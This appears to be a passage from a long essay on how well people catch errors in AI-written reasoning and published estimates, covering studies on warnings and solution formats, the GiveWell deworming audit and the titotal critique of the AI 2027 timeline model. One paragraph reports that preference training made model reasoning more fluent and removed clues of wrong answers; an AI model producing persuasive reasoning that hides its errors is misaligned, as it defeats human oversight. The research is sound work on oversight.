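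This experiment used true-or-false claims and had only three wrong answers. But it is closer to checking an AI's breakdown than the apartment experiments are, because each claim came with its own set of steps.

### Flagging the doubtful number

The evidence for warnings is more encouraging. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length, a small decomposition that divides one number by another. Their paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, shares two authors with the apartment paper. In the first experiment, some people used a search tool built on a language model that had been told to show its work. On the last question, the tool tended to use a wrong input for one car, giving its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made a large car look tiny. Only 47% of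 the tool's users chose the right car, compared with 93% of people using an ordinary search engine. Nobody who got the wrong figure asked the tool about it again.

In a second experiment with 120 people, the tool coloured a figure red if the language model had given it a probability of 50% or less. Accuracy on the faulty question was 26% with no colouring, 53% with red alone, and 58% when the tool also coloured the more probable figures green. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask again, and they did no noticeable harm on the questions where the tool was right.

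Nearly half of the people who got the warning still chose the wrong car, though, and both experiments tested warnings under favourable conditions. Spatharioti and colleagues designed the faulty question so that the tool would probably be both wrong and unsure. The apartment researchers knew which apartments were odd and put the warnings there. A real warning system would miss some faults and flag some correct figures, and people might come to assume that unflagged numbers are correct. It also couldn't easily flag a missing factor.

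People who estimate first can still be influenced by the model if they review cases one at a time. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, people made a first estimate for each apartment and then saw the model before moving on to the next. Those who saw the two-feature formula soon began making first estimates that were closer to the model's predictions, apparently because they had absorbed the weights. An overseer who reviews many AI estimates built from the same factors could be influenced in the same way, so it would be safer to write down all their own estimates before opening any of the AI's.

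### When showing the workings helps

Other studies have found more favorable results for visible workings. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people forecast demand for bicycles with help from a model. Those who could see how the model used each feature had lower average errors, whether or not they could adjust its predictions. This result was only a trend in the averages, and it concerns overall accuracy rather than whether people caught the model's worst mistakes.

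*Comparables XAI* (2026) reports how people reacted to several kinds of explanations for predicted house prices, salaries and energy use. Some less technical participants struggled to understand the factors in a linear model. But one participant objected that a salary model gave too much weight to education, saying that nobody cares about a degree after 25 years of work. Someone who saw only the predicted salary could not have made that objection.

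*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) may reconcile these findings. It argues that the benefit of an explanation depends on how much effort it takes to check compared with doing the task. On this account, earlier studies found no benefit because checking the explanation was about as much work as solving the problem, and both were hard. If so, a breakdown should help most with arithmetic slips and wrong inputs, which are easy to check, and least with missing factors, since finding one can take almost as much work as making the estimate.

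## People searching AI-written solutions for planted errors

Zhou and colleagues directly tested how well people check an AI's working by having students look for planted errors in AI-written solutions to school arithmetic problems. The 125 undergraduates, from two American universities, each judged ten solutions of four to seven steps. In one problem, a bathroom floor is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long, and the question is its area in square feet. The solution converts tiles to inches and inches to feet, then multiplies 5 feet by 10 feet to get 50.

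Each student saw the solutions in one of four formats, picked at random. The reasoning was the same in all four. The first was plain text, the way chatbots usually write. The second showed one step at a time, with the key quantities in colour. The third turned each step into a line of simplified computer code, and the fourth drew the quantities as boxes joined by arrows.

| Format | Right verdict on the solution | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
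|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People did significantly better with each of the three alternatives than with plain text, both on verdicts and on finding the faulty step. The alternatives did not differ significantly from each other, and none was significantly faster than plain text. The paper reports the same overall test result for verdicts, faulty steps and times, almost certainly a copying mistake, but it gives separate figures for the comparisons between pairs of formats.

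We can't tell from the experiment which feature helped. The three alternatives also put the problem and a summary of its numbers next to the working, so students may have benefited from the summary as much as from the graph or the code.

The task was also easier than most audits. Undergraduates can solve school arithmetic themselves, and every input is in the question. A student can catch a wrong number of tiles by rereading the problem, but someone who doubts the 20% in the leak estimate has to find a source.

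### Nine faulty solutions in ten

The verdict figures are the share of correct verdicts on all ten solutions, nine of which were faulty, although the published abstract calls them an error detection rate.

We can still calculate limits for the true detection rate. Plain-text readers caught between 71% of the faulty solutions, if they all accepted the one sound solution, and 82%, if they all rejected it. Graph readers caught between 84% and 95%. These ranges don't overlap, so graph readers caught more errors regardless of how either group judged the sound solution. The ranges for the other two formats overlap with the one for plain text.

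We know much less about false alarms. Zhou and colleagues plot students' accuracy on the sound solutions but don't discuss it. Each student judged only one sound solution, giving about 31 judgments per format, so any false alarm rate could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The researchers included only one because a balanced test with all nine kinds of error would have needed 18 solutions, and they worried that students would tire.

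When most of the solutions in a study are faulty, a format that merely makes people more suspicious will seem to make them better at finding errors. Suppose a new format leads people to flag 10 percentage points more of the faulty solutions and 10 points more of the sound ones. They are no better at telling the two apart, but if nine solutions in ten are faulty, their share of correct verdicts rises by 8 points. If half are faulty, it stays the same. In an office where one estimate in twenty is faulty, it falls by 9 points.

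Suspicion alone can't explain the results, though, because students also had to name the faulty step. Someone guessing among four to seven steps would be right 14% to 25% of the time. The graph's advantage over plain text was bigger for naming the step (19 points) than for verdicts (12 points). It is unclear whether the step-naming percentages cover all the faulty solutions or only the ones that students had flagged. If they cover only the flagged ones, plain-text readers both caught and located about half of the errors.

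### Steps that are missing

The formats did not differ significantly on any one of the nine kinds of error, which isn't surprising with about 31 answers per format for each kind. The alternative formats tended to score higher on most kinds, but the data can't establish whether a graph helps people notice a particular kind of error, such as a missing step.

Missing steps seem especially hard to notice. In an experiment with planted errors reported in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omitted steps were the hardest kind of error to detect, and readers missed them in nearly 60% of cases. Readers agreed with the incomplete reasoning almost as much as with sound reasoning, giving average ratings of 4.00 for the incomplete reasoning and 4.21 for the sound. The paper suggests that people assume a missing step was too obvious to write down.

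A missing factor may be even harder to spot. A careful reader could notice the jump where an argument skips a step, but the leak estimate has no such jump where it leaves out businesses, because the multiplication still works without them.

### The same answer with and without its reasoning

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues compared ways of showing the steps. Everyone saw them, so it didn't test whether people find more errors with the steps than without. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes another experiment on checking AI answers, but both of its groups also saw reasoning steps.

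No one appears to have published the obvious experiment, which would give one group an AI's estimate with its factors and another group only the total, then ask both to find out whether the estimate is wrong. Two similar experiments from 2026 used answers to mathematics and science problems.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, because they wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each right verdict. Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw one of these: the AI's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer written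 afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

The first two columns of figures below follow from the published accuracy and the share of right answers that people accepted. The last two show what the accuracy would be with other mixes of right and wrong answers, if people still caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as in the study.

| What people saw | Wrong answers caught | False alarms | Accuracy, half wrong (actual) | Accuracy if nine in ten were wrong | Accuracy if one in twenty were wrong |
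|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47% | 39% | 54% | 48% | 60% |
| Full reasoning | 45% | 24% | 60% | 48% | 74% |
| Summary of reasoning | 48% | 35% | 56% | 50% | 64% |
| Argument for | 42% | 25% | 58% | 45% | 73% |
| Arguments for and against | 53% | 32% | 60% | 55% | 67% |

Seeing the full reasoning raised people's accuracy from 54% to 60%, but they caught slightly fewer errors with it. The whole gain came from people marking fewer correct answers as wrong. The size of such a gain depends on the share of answers that are wrong, so the reasoning would have looked useless if nine in ten had been wrong and very successful if only one in twenty had been.

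Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures are slightly more favorable to reasoning, since people who saw the full reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones. They also conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The group shown those arguments caught the most errors, but its 6-point lead over the answer-only group could easily be chance, because each group judged fewer than 100 wrong answers.

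Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, ran a smaller study with 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test. Each student judged eight answers to competition mathematics problems without seeing the reasoning and eight with it. They were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it, or about four fewer correct verdicts out of 152. The students already judged the answers well without the reasoning, so seeing it could help them little.

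The researchers gave the same answers to AI judges. When the judges had to respond immediately, without working through the problem, seeing the reasoning raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%. So reasoning can help a judge who has no other way to tell whether an answer is right. The high-school graduates were in the same position, but the reasoning didn't help them catch errors, probably because many of them couldn't follow the steps and the AI judges could. Consistent with this, Palod and colleagues found that the reasoning and its summary seemed most useful on problems that people felt familiar with.

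Errors may be harder to find in solutions written by better models. Using AI judges, Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to give reasoning that was less useful for telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They also followed two small models through training. Before one of them, Tulu, was trained on preferences between pairs of responses, judges that had accepted a wrong answer to a school arithmetic problem rejected it 72% of the time after reading the reasoning. After that training, the figure fell to 60%. The researchers suggest that the training made the reasoning more fluent and removed clues that something was wrong.

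### Letting people edit the assumptions

An earlier project tried to let people correct the parts as well as read them. For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024) first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. Users struggled to identify the AI's assumptions about the data. They often had to infer them from the code and then go back and forth with the chatbot to change them.

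The researchers built two tools on GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since overtaken. One split the analysis into steps, each with a few assumptions and a piece of code. The other listed all its assumptions about the data, then a plan, then the code. Users could edit any of these. For comparison, they also built an ordinary chat version, which listed its assumptions but didn't let users edit them.

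Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in the programming language Python used all three versions for two tasks each. The researchers had made the data messy enough that the AI failed every task in all ten trial runs. One task was to list the five highest-rated Nivea products. The AI overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and failed to clean up the ratings column.

Users felt more in control with the two new tools and found it easier to check and correct the AI. One said that when the assumptions were fixed, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". But users were no more successful with the new tools and no faster. In 31 of the 108 attempts, they said they had finished while the answer still contained a mistake, and the researchers had to give a hint. They gave 13 hints with the chat version, 10 with the tool that showed everything at once and 8 with the step-by-step tool, but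 these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.606). Users also felt overwhelmed by the tool that showed everything at once.

Users missed mistakes in more than a quarter of attempts, even though they knew their job was to find them. Since every first answer was wrong, the experiment couldn't show how often users would have changed a correct one. The chat version also listed its assumptions, so this was another comparison between ways of showing the parts.

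### A tool that marks the suspect steps

The tool in *When the Chain Breaks* marks suspect steps in red so that people don't have to check 97 steps one at a time. It splits the AI's reasoning into sentences and picks out those that make a checkable claim. It looks up factual claims on the web. To check the logic, a language model translates each step and its premises into formal statements, and another program tests whether the step follows.

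The researchers tested the tool on 13 long pieces of reasoning in which people had labelled the faulty sentences. On average, the tool caught 80% of these sentences, but only 31% of its flags were right. In one case with 154 checkable sentences, about one flag in twenty was right. With a simple prompt, GPT-5, an ordinary language model, caught fewer errors (66%), but a larger share of its flags were right (43%).

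The designers chose to accept the false alarms because a reader may have to search the whole text for an error the tool misses, while a false alarm takes only a short check. The tool flags a factual claim whenever the web evidence is missing or contradictory, and an inference whenever it depends on an unstated assumption. It should catch some of the omitted steps that human readers pass over, but it should also flag many harmless shortcuts. About 44% of the false alarms came from the tool misjudging an early step and then flagging later ones that depended on it. A reader who checks the early step first can quickly dismiss many of the later flags.

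It isn't clear whether people would keep checking the flags if most flags were wrong. Sixteen people tried the tool and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. But there was no comparison group, and the researchers reported ratings and interviews, not how many errors people found. Users could often diagnose a factual error immediately from the evidence on the screen. Logical errors took longer because the tool could show where the problem was without explaining it. If the same holds for estimates, a tool like this would help more with wrong inputs than with wrong rules for combining them.

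### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave their checkers much more time in *Confirmation bias*. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. The freelancers knew that the AI was usually but not always right. For each question, they saw the AI's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

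Half of them also got a list of questions to look into, written by the same AI and ranked by priority. One problem was to choose the better of two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The translations differed by one word, and the list began with looking up the two words that differed. The list split the checking into parts, much as a breakdown splits an estimate.

The list didn't help. People with it got 73% of the questions right, and people without it got 74%. The AI was right 75% of the time, so they would have done just as well by accepting all its answers. Among the first 67 people, those with the list did slightly worse. Among the other 39, who earned a bonus for each correct answer, the list made no clear difference. The quality of the lists may partly explain this, since experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert.

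The freelancers stated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and after their research. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. They suspect that finding support for any of the AI's claims made people more confident in its conclusion.

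A breakdown gives a checker plenty of claims to confirm. If someone looks up the population, water use and leakage rate in the leak estimate and finds all three about right, they may well trust the faulty total more.

But the experiment doesn't prove that confirmation bias was the cause. The online sources may have been misleading on the questions the AI got wrong. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answers and also got 73% right. Ten is a very small group, but there is no sign that seeing the AI's answer first made people less accurate. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers.

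In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people on their own. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to be right. Those who did well may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. This strategy requires no skill at finding errors, and it will help less as models correctly answer more of the questions that people can answer themselves.

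In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, showing people AI-written arguments for both possible answers did make them more accurate on the questions that the AI got wrong. The 192 participants each questioned a chatbot about four problems, and half of them saw the arguments first. Over all the questions, that half were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and neither group beat the AI's own 75%.

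## Two published models checked by outsiders: deworming costs and the AI 2027 timeline

Unlike the researchers in those experiments, someone who audits a published estimate has no answer key and may not be able to see the working. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, was in that position when it looked into the cost of deworming. A 2006 report on health priorities in developing countries, from the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two partners, put the cost of treating children for intestinal worms at $3.41 per year of healthy life gained. Only one other measure in the report was better value. In 2011 GiveWell obtained the spreadsheet behind the figure and found five errors, which it describes in *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*. Correcting them raised the cost to $326.43, almost a hundred times as much.

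### Eleven million lost years against 31,000

The figure appeared in the 2006 report without the full calculation. GiveWell doubted it because it didn't fit what they knew about the treatment, and because another study had put the cost at $280. Over several months they wrote to six scholars with some connection to the estimate. Meanwhile, a volunteer made a separate estimate from the papers these scholars recommended, which should have been the same evidence, and got a much higher cost. Eventually the scholars sent the spreadsheet.

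Its creator had divided the cost of treating a group of schoolchildren by the healthy years they gained. The healthy years were a sum over the symptoms of three kinds of worm. For each symptom, the creator multiplied together the number of children cured, how long the symptom lasts, and a severity weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death).

Once GiveWell could see the parts of the estimate, it noticed that nearly all the benefit came from one symptom, mental impairment caused by roundworm. According to the spreadsheet, 45,060 of 208,530 children in Latin America had it, or about 22%. Its severity weight was 0.463, not far below the 0.6 for blindness. GiveWell reasoned that if roundworm did that much harm to a fifth of children, people working in global health would give it far more attention.

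They then compared this one part with a published total. Latin America had 110 million children aged 5 to 14, so the spreadsheet implied:

22% × 110 million × 0.463 = 11.2 million healthy years lost per year

The official figure for all roundworm symptoms was 31,000 in those children and only 915,000 worldwide. A single symptom can't do more harm than all the symptoms together, so something in the line had to be wrong. The comparison revealed the error because the line's figure was too high by a factor of 360. Comparing the leak estimate with known totals had revealed nothing, because its errors were only tens of percent and water companies vary by more than that.

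### The five errors

The number of sick children came from a table with a column headed only "A/B". Scholars who had worked on the calculation disagreed about what the column meant. GiveWell asked one of the people who wrote the table, and she sent the unpublished paper the table came from. The column gave the number of children at risk of the impairment, and only about 5% of them had the impairment. The spreadsheet's creator had counted them all as ill, which made the figure 20 times too high.

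The same column also used the wrong population. The table gave 4,506 children at risk per 100,000, which is 45,060 per million. The creator entered 45,060 for a group of only 208,530 children, the number of that age among a million people of all ages, which made the rate another 4.8 times too high. Correcting both errors lowers the share of children with the impairment from 22% to 0.23%.

The third error was the severity weight, which was 0.463 and should have been 0.024. The creator had copied it correctly from the *Global Burden of Disease*, the standard reference, but the reference was wrong. GiveWell found the same number in a library copy of the 1996 edition. A comparison across the three worms revealed the mistake. The same impairment had a weight of 0.024 when whipworm or hookworm caused it, but the roundworm row listed that weight beside a different symptom, blockage of the intestine.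 Someone had swapped the two weights. A co-author of the reference confirmed this and said that his team had already corrected the spreadsheets for the World Health Organization's own estimates. That may be why the official total was accurate enough to reveal the wrong weight.

A checker who looked up 0.463 in the cited source would therefore have approved it.

The other two errors concerned whipworm. The creator had swapped another pair of severity weights, this time in the spreadsheet itself. The creator had also entered the duration of one symptom as 0.05 years instead of a full year, probably by copying the roundworm figure. The short duration made deworming look worse than it was.

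We can work out how many of the three roundworm errors the official total would have caught if each had been the only one.

| Errors left in the figure for roundworm impairment | Healthy years lost per year | Compared with the official 31,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 11.2 million | 360 times |
| Children at risk counted as ill | 119,000 | 3.8 times |
| Wrong severity weight | 115,000 | 3.7 times |
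| Wrong population base | 28,500 | 0.9 times |
| None | 5,900 | 0.2 times |

The wrong population base would have passed a check against the total, though it would have left almost nothing for the other symptoms. Such a check catches only errors that make a part larger than the total. The total covered only roundworm, so it could not reveal the whipworm errors.

### What each correction did to the price

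GiveWell recorded the cost at several stages of the audit, partly in a second post later that year, *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates*.

| Errors corrected | Cost per healthy year |
|---|---|
| None | $3.41 |
| Roundworm severity weight | $23.92 |
| At-risk count, population base and whipworm weights | $256 |
| At-risk count, population base and roundworm weight | $515 |
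| All except the whipworm duration | $529 |
| All five | $326 |

Correcting the roundworm weight alone multiplies the cost by 7, correcting the items in the third row multiplies it by 75, and correcting all four multiplies it by 155. If the first two effects compounded, the last figure would be more than 500. They don't because the harm from roundworm impairment, which the spreadsheet had overstated about 1,850-fold, was one term in a sum. Once a correction has shrunk that term, most of the benefit comes from relieving other symptoms, and shrinking the term further changes little. An auditor therefore can't say how much an error matters without saying which other errors remain. In a pure product of factors, like the leak estimate, the order of the corrections wouldn't matter.

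The figure had stood for five years, and many publications had cited it, including an article in *The Lancet*. GiveWell suggests that few readers know roughly what a healthy year should cost, and that worm specialists may not have the time to check a calculation in detail, or know the health measure and the spreadsheet software well enough to do it. It adds that a wrong figure in aid work may never produce a visibly strange result. The same 2006 report also gave the cost of treating another worm disease as $3.36 on one page and $336, the correct figure, on another.

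GiveWell believes that a worm specialist would have caught the main errors by checking the calculation independently. That is plausible, because nearly all the benefit came from a symptom that specialists knew to be rare and mild. But some of the scholars who sent the spreadsheet had worked on it, so seeing the factors and knowing the subject weren't enough to catch the errors, though nobody seems to have asked these scholars to look for mistakes.

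### How much a careful inspection misses

GiveWell's first email to the spreadsheet's creator listed only four of the five errors. When GiveWell rechecked its own attempt to add long-term effects, it found substantial mistakes there too. In the comments under the post, a GiveWell staff member mentioned another fault that the post had left out, which implicitly gave every region equal weight regardless of how many children lived there.

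Controlled experiments suggest that this is normal. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Raymond Panko planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and had 60 information-systems students inspect it, first alone and then in groups of three. He took steps to stop them from rushing. The students found 63% of the errors when working alone and 83% in groups.

The group meetings turned up no new errors and only pooled what the three members had already found. For an overseer, a meeting about an estimate therefore can't replace separate checks beforehand. If each member had an independent 63% chance of finding each error, at least one of the three would have found it 95% of the time (1 − 0.37³). The groups found well under 95% of the errors, most likely because some errors were hard for nearly everyone to find. If so, adding more inspectors with the same training would help less than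 this calculation implies.

Computer programs are no easier to check than spreadsheets. In *Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko (2000) cites experiments in which people who inspected program code caught only about half the errors. Yet he reports that inspecting every cell was the only method anyone had shown to work on spreadsheets.

Panko (2007) reports that people who build spreadsheets leave uncorrected errors in 2% to 5% of formulas. If errors occur independently, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has an 87% chance of containing at least one error at the lower rate and a 99% chance at the higher rate. An inspector with a 63% chance of catching each error would find all of a set of five only about 10% of the time. By that standard, GiveWell's four out of five was a good first pass. Its auditors also had a harder job than the students, because they had to track down an unpublished paper to learn what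 a column meant.

An AI's short breakdowns have far fewer formulas than these spreadsheets, so an inspector should miss fewer mistakes. But the two most damaging mistakes in the deworming estimate, the at-risk count and the severity weight, could both have occurred in an estimate with only four numbers.

### A forecast with its code attached

Anyone could download the AI 2027 forecast and check it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes far more capable than people during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their medians (the dates by which they gave this even odds of happening) were somewhat later. Supporting documents explained the numbers, and one came with a simulation of about 300 lines of code that predicted when AI would surpass human programmers.

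A computational physicist who writes as titotal critiqued this simulation in their spare time. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) focuses on the predicted arrival date of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does a programmer's job much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland, who had built much of the model, checked a draft of the critique for factual errors.

The simpler of the model's two methods uses a measure called the time horizon. An AI with a time horizon of 15 minutes can complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The method starts from that horizon in 2025 and estimates when it will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Of the two main forecasters, Lifland put the required horizon at 10 years of human work and his colleague put it at a month and a half.

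The forecasters divided most of their confidence about equally between two curves. In one, the horizon doubles at a steady rate, apart from a separate allowance for AI speeding up AI research. In the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

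As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years, so the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months. Beyond that, the equation's results are meaningless. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number with a negative real part.

### Fifteen nanoseconds

The 45 months depend only on the first doubling time and the 10%, not on the AI's starting ability or the ability it needs to reach. A Reddit user called mambo-12345 showed this by changing the simulation's starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter and far too short for any task. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

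To make the reason easier to see, the table leaves out the rest of the model. It shows how many months the horizon takes to reach each forecaster's threshold, counting 2,000 working hours as a year.

| Threshold | Doubling time | Start at 15 minutes | Start at 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | Always 4.5 months | 45 | 206 |
| 1.5 months of work | 10% shorter each time | 29 | 45 |
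| 10 years of work | Always 4.5 months | 73 | 234 |
| 10 years of work | 10% shorter each time | 37 | 45 |

Starting at 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings. They take more than 13 years at a steady rate, but add 8 to 16 months on the accelerating curve.

In the full simulation, the change moved the median to 2035, presumably because the runs with steadier growth now took much longer. The most likely date was less than 45 months after the start because the simulation also included shorter doubling times and allowed for AI speeding up research.

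In this kind of test, the checker sets an input that ought to matter a great deal to an absurd value and sees whether the output changes. This takes little effort and no expertise in the subject. The checker doesn't need a known answer to compare with, only a calculation they can rerun. The test also catches a fault that looking up the factors would miss, because 15 minutes and 4.5 months were both defensible numbers for early 2025 and the fault was in the rule that combined them.

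Changing the 10% has the opposite effect. The horizon becomes infinite after 90 months at 5%, and after 30 months at 15%. The forecasters treated this number as exactly known, although they allowed for uncertainty in most of the others. In episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland recalled the reasoning as "We'll just set it to 0.9, seems roughly reasonable".

### Is the infinity a mistake?

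A curve that reaches infinity can make sense. Lifland argued on AXRP that AI will eventually beat the best people at tasks of every length. Its success rate would then stay high however long the task is, so its time horizon would be infinite. A steady rate of doubling never reaches infinity, so growth would have to accelerate at some point. He also thinks that someone who can already do a 100-year task needs few new skills for a 500-year one.

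If this is right, it supports some accelerating curve but gives no reason to choose that particular one, or to expect it to reach infinity within four years. The podcast's host asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately choose 2045. Lifland replied that this problem was unavoidable until forecasters agree on a trend to extrapolate.

Past data couldn't settle the matter either. When titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the 11 available measurements, both fit almost equally well. By 2030, one curve reached infinity, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

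### Other checks on the same code

There was no official total to compare the forecast with, so titotal applied part of it to the past. The simulation's formula for how much AI speeds up AI research implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had written that AI tools had sped up one major part of that progress by only 3% to 30%. The check pointed to what turned out to be the most consequential error in the model.

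The forecasters preferred their second method, which began by estimating when AI would match the best human score on a set of research tasks. The document showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the code used dates that the forecasters had picked themselves. One forecaster's most likely date fell outside the curve's range. A reader who checked the curve would have been auditing a part that had no direct effect on the answer.

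Titotal had to make a correction on this point too. The critique originally called the document's account a falsehood, but titotal withdrew the word and apologised because a table in the document did list the dates the forecasters had chosen.

### The reply and the rebuilt model

Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author. They thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for finding the mistakes and dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth. They admitted that a graph they had circulated didn't represent the model's typical output. But they defended using judgement where data were lacking, and maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, with a chance above 10% even without the accelerating curve. At first they didn't expect the critique to move their median much, but Lifland later added that it plausibly would.

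The dates did move, but mostly for a different reason. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, rebuilt its model as the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new median for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old model. The group attributed most of the change to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and less to new evidence.

Lifland explained the old error on the AXRP podcast. In the model, if AI made researchers twice as productive, progress became twice as fast and stayed that way. But researchers use up the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. In his extreme example, an AI that made research a million times faster would still achieve little if the algorithms were already close to their limit.

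Lifland kept the accelerating curve, which had drawn the most criticism, and raised its weight from 45% in the original model to about 90% in the new one. But he replaced the fixed 10% with a range. To set the range, he first wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be, without knowing what dates his answers would imply.

### The forecast moves back towards 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Kokotajlo's own forecast was already getting earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for a somewhat weaker milestone, an "automated coder" that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

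By August it was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses" and added two other methods, one using the speedup that programmers get from AI and one using company revenue. They found it somewhat reassuring that all three methods gave similar dates.

New evidence undercut that reassurance in less than three months. METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, which is five months ahead of the original scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance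 of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher, an AI good enough to replace the best human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This milestone is harder than the automated coder. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate, the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

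These methods are not fully independent of each other. The filtered model relies on METR's estimate for Anthropic, and another method extends a graph Anthropic published of how much of its own research it has automated. If Anthropic is unusual, or if outsiders have misread conditions there, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

### Refuting the working and refuting the answer

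titotal's critique of AI 2027 gave good reasons not to believe the 2027 date on the strength of that model, but it didn't show that superhuman AI won't arrive in 2027. titotal declined to offer a forecast and instead drew six curves, each defensible with plausible arguments, without endorsing any. Their predictions for the arrival of superhuman coders range from less than a year away to never.

How much the critique should change someone's mind depends on what else they were relying on. A reader who had no view before seeing the model should go back to having none. Kokotajlo's median was already about 2027 when he and Lifland began the scenario in 2024, because he thought AI mainly lacked training on long tasks and that more of it might be enough. Lifland told AXRP that the published timeline forecasts mostly explained the team's reasoning, and that changing the scenario's dates to fit them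 would have been a lot of work. Working on the model did make Lifland's own forecast earlier, but the scenario's date came before the calculation, so the case for it didn't rest on the calculation alone.

GiveWell could go further because it could look up the right values or ask for them. When it replaced 0.463 with 0.024 and 22% with 0.23%, it got a new cost, which showed that $3.41 was wrong as well as badly derived. Nobody could do the same for the 10%, because there was no true value to replace it with.

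The original calculation had deliberately counted only one year of benefit, and adding long-term effects lowered the corrected cost from $326 to $138. The volunteer's independent estimate, which used cheaper treatment, was about $83. GiveWell's own best guess for deworming as a whole was $30 to $80, roughly 9 to 23 times the published figure but still below the $100 that the World Bank had initially used as its threshold for highly cost-effective treatments. GiveWell still considered deworming a highly promising use of money.

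The same caution applies if the forecast comes true. If a superhuman AI researcher appeared in 2027, the scenario's date would look good, but the April 2025 model would still be flawed. It left out the growing difficulty of research and would have given nearly the same date starting from an AI that could barely do anything.

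## Judges who each see one step: Ought's film-review experiment and the limits of local checking

GiveWell and titotal each had to understand much of a model before they could say what was wrong with it. Supporters of factored cognition hope to make that unnecessary. If each step of an argument is small enough to check on its own, many people, or many copies of an AI, could together check an argument that none of them understands as a whole.

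Ought also wanted to produce examples for training AI. An AI can learn to imitate careful thinking only from recorded examples, and the only concrete way Ought knew to produce them was to have people break their thinking into many small, explicit tasks. An AI that had learned these tasks could then repeat them on a scale no team of people could match. This idea is central to iterated distillation and amplification, the researcher Paul Christiano's approach to making AI systems do what people intend.

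### Forty-nine arguments about film reviews

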